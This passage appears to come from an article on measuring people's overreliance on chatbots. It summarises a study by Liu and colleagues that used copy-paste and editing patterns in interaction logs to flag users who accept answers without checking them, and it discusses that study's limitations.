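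The easiest proposal for researchers to adopt is to record whether people check the chatbot's answers. Researchers can log how often a person opens a source or asks a follow-up question, and how confident that person is in their final answer. These records can help identify people who accept correct answers without checking them and may well accept the next wrong one.

Liu and colleagues tried to identify overreliance from such records. They logged participants' clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting, divided the logs into windows of 10 to 60 seconds, and used software to group similar sequences. In the trip-planning task, people with high overreliance scores typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. People with low scores typically did so one to three times a minute, sometimes edited what they had pasted, and were more likely to begin by reading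 the task.

This could eventually let a product warn people while they are still working, without an answer key. But copying is partly the outcome the researchers wanted to predict, because anyone who pastes a paragraph also pastes its errors. The patterns also differed between tasks, and the researchers selected them from 154 groups of sequences produced by only 77 people, so others need to test them on new participants. One pattern suggests that time is not a reliable sign of scrutiny. In the ranking task, some people with high scores paused for a long time before typing a question to the chatbot, then adopted its answer anyway.
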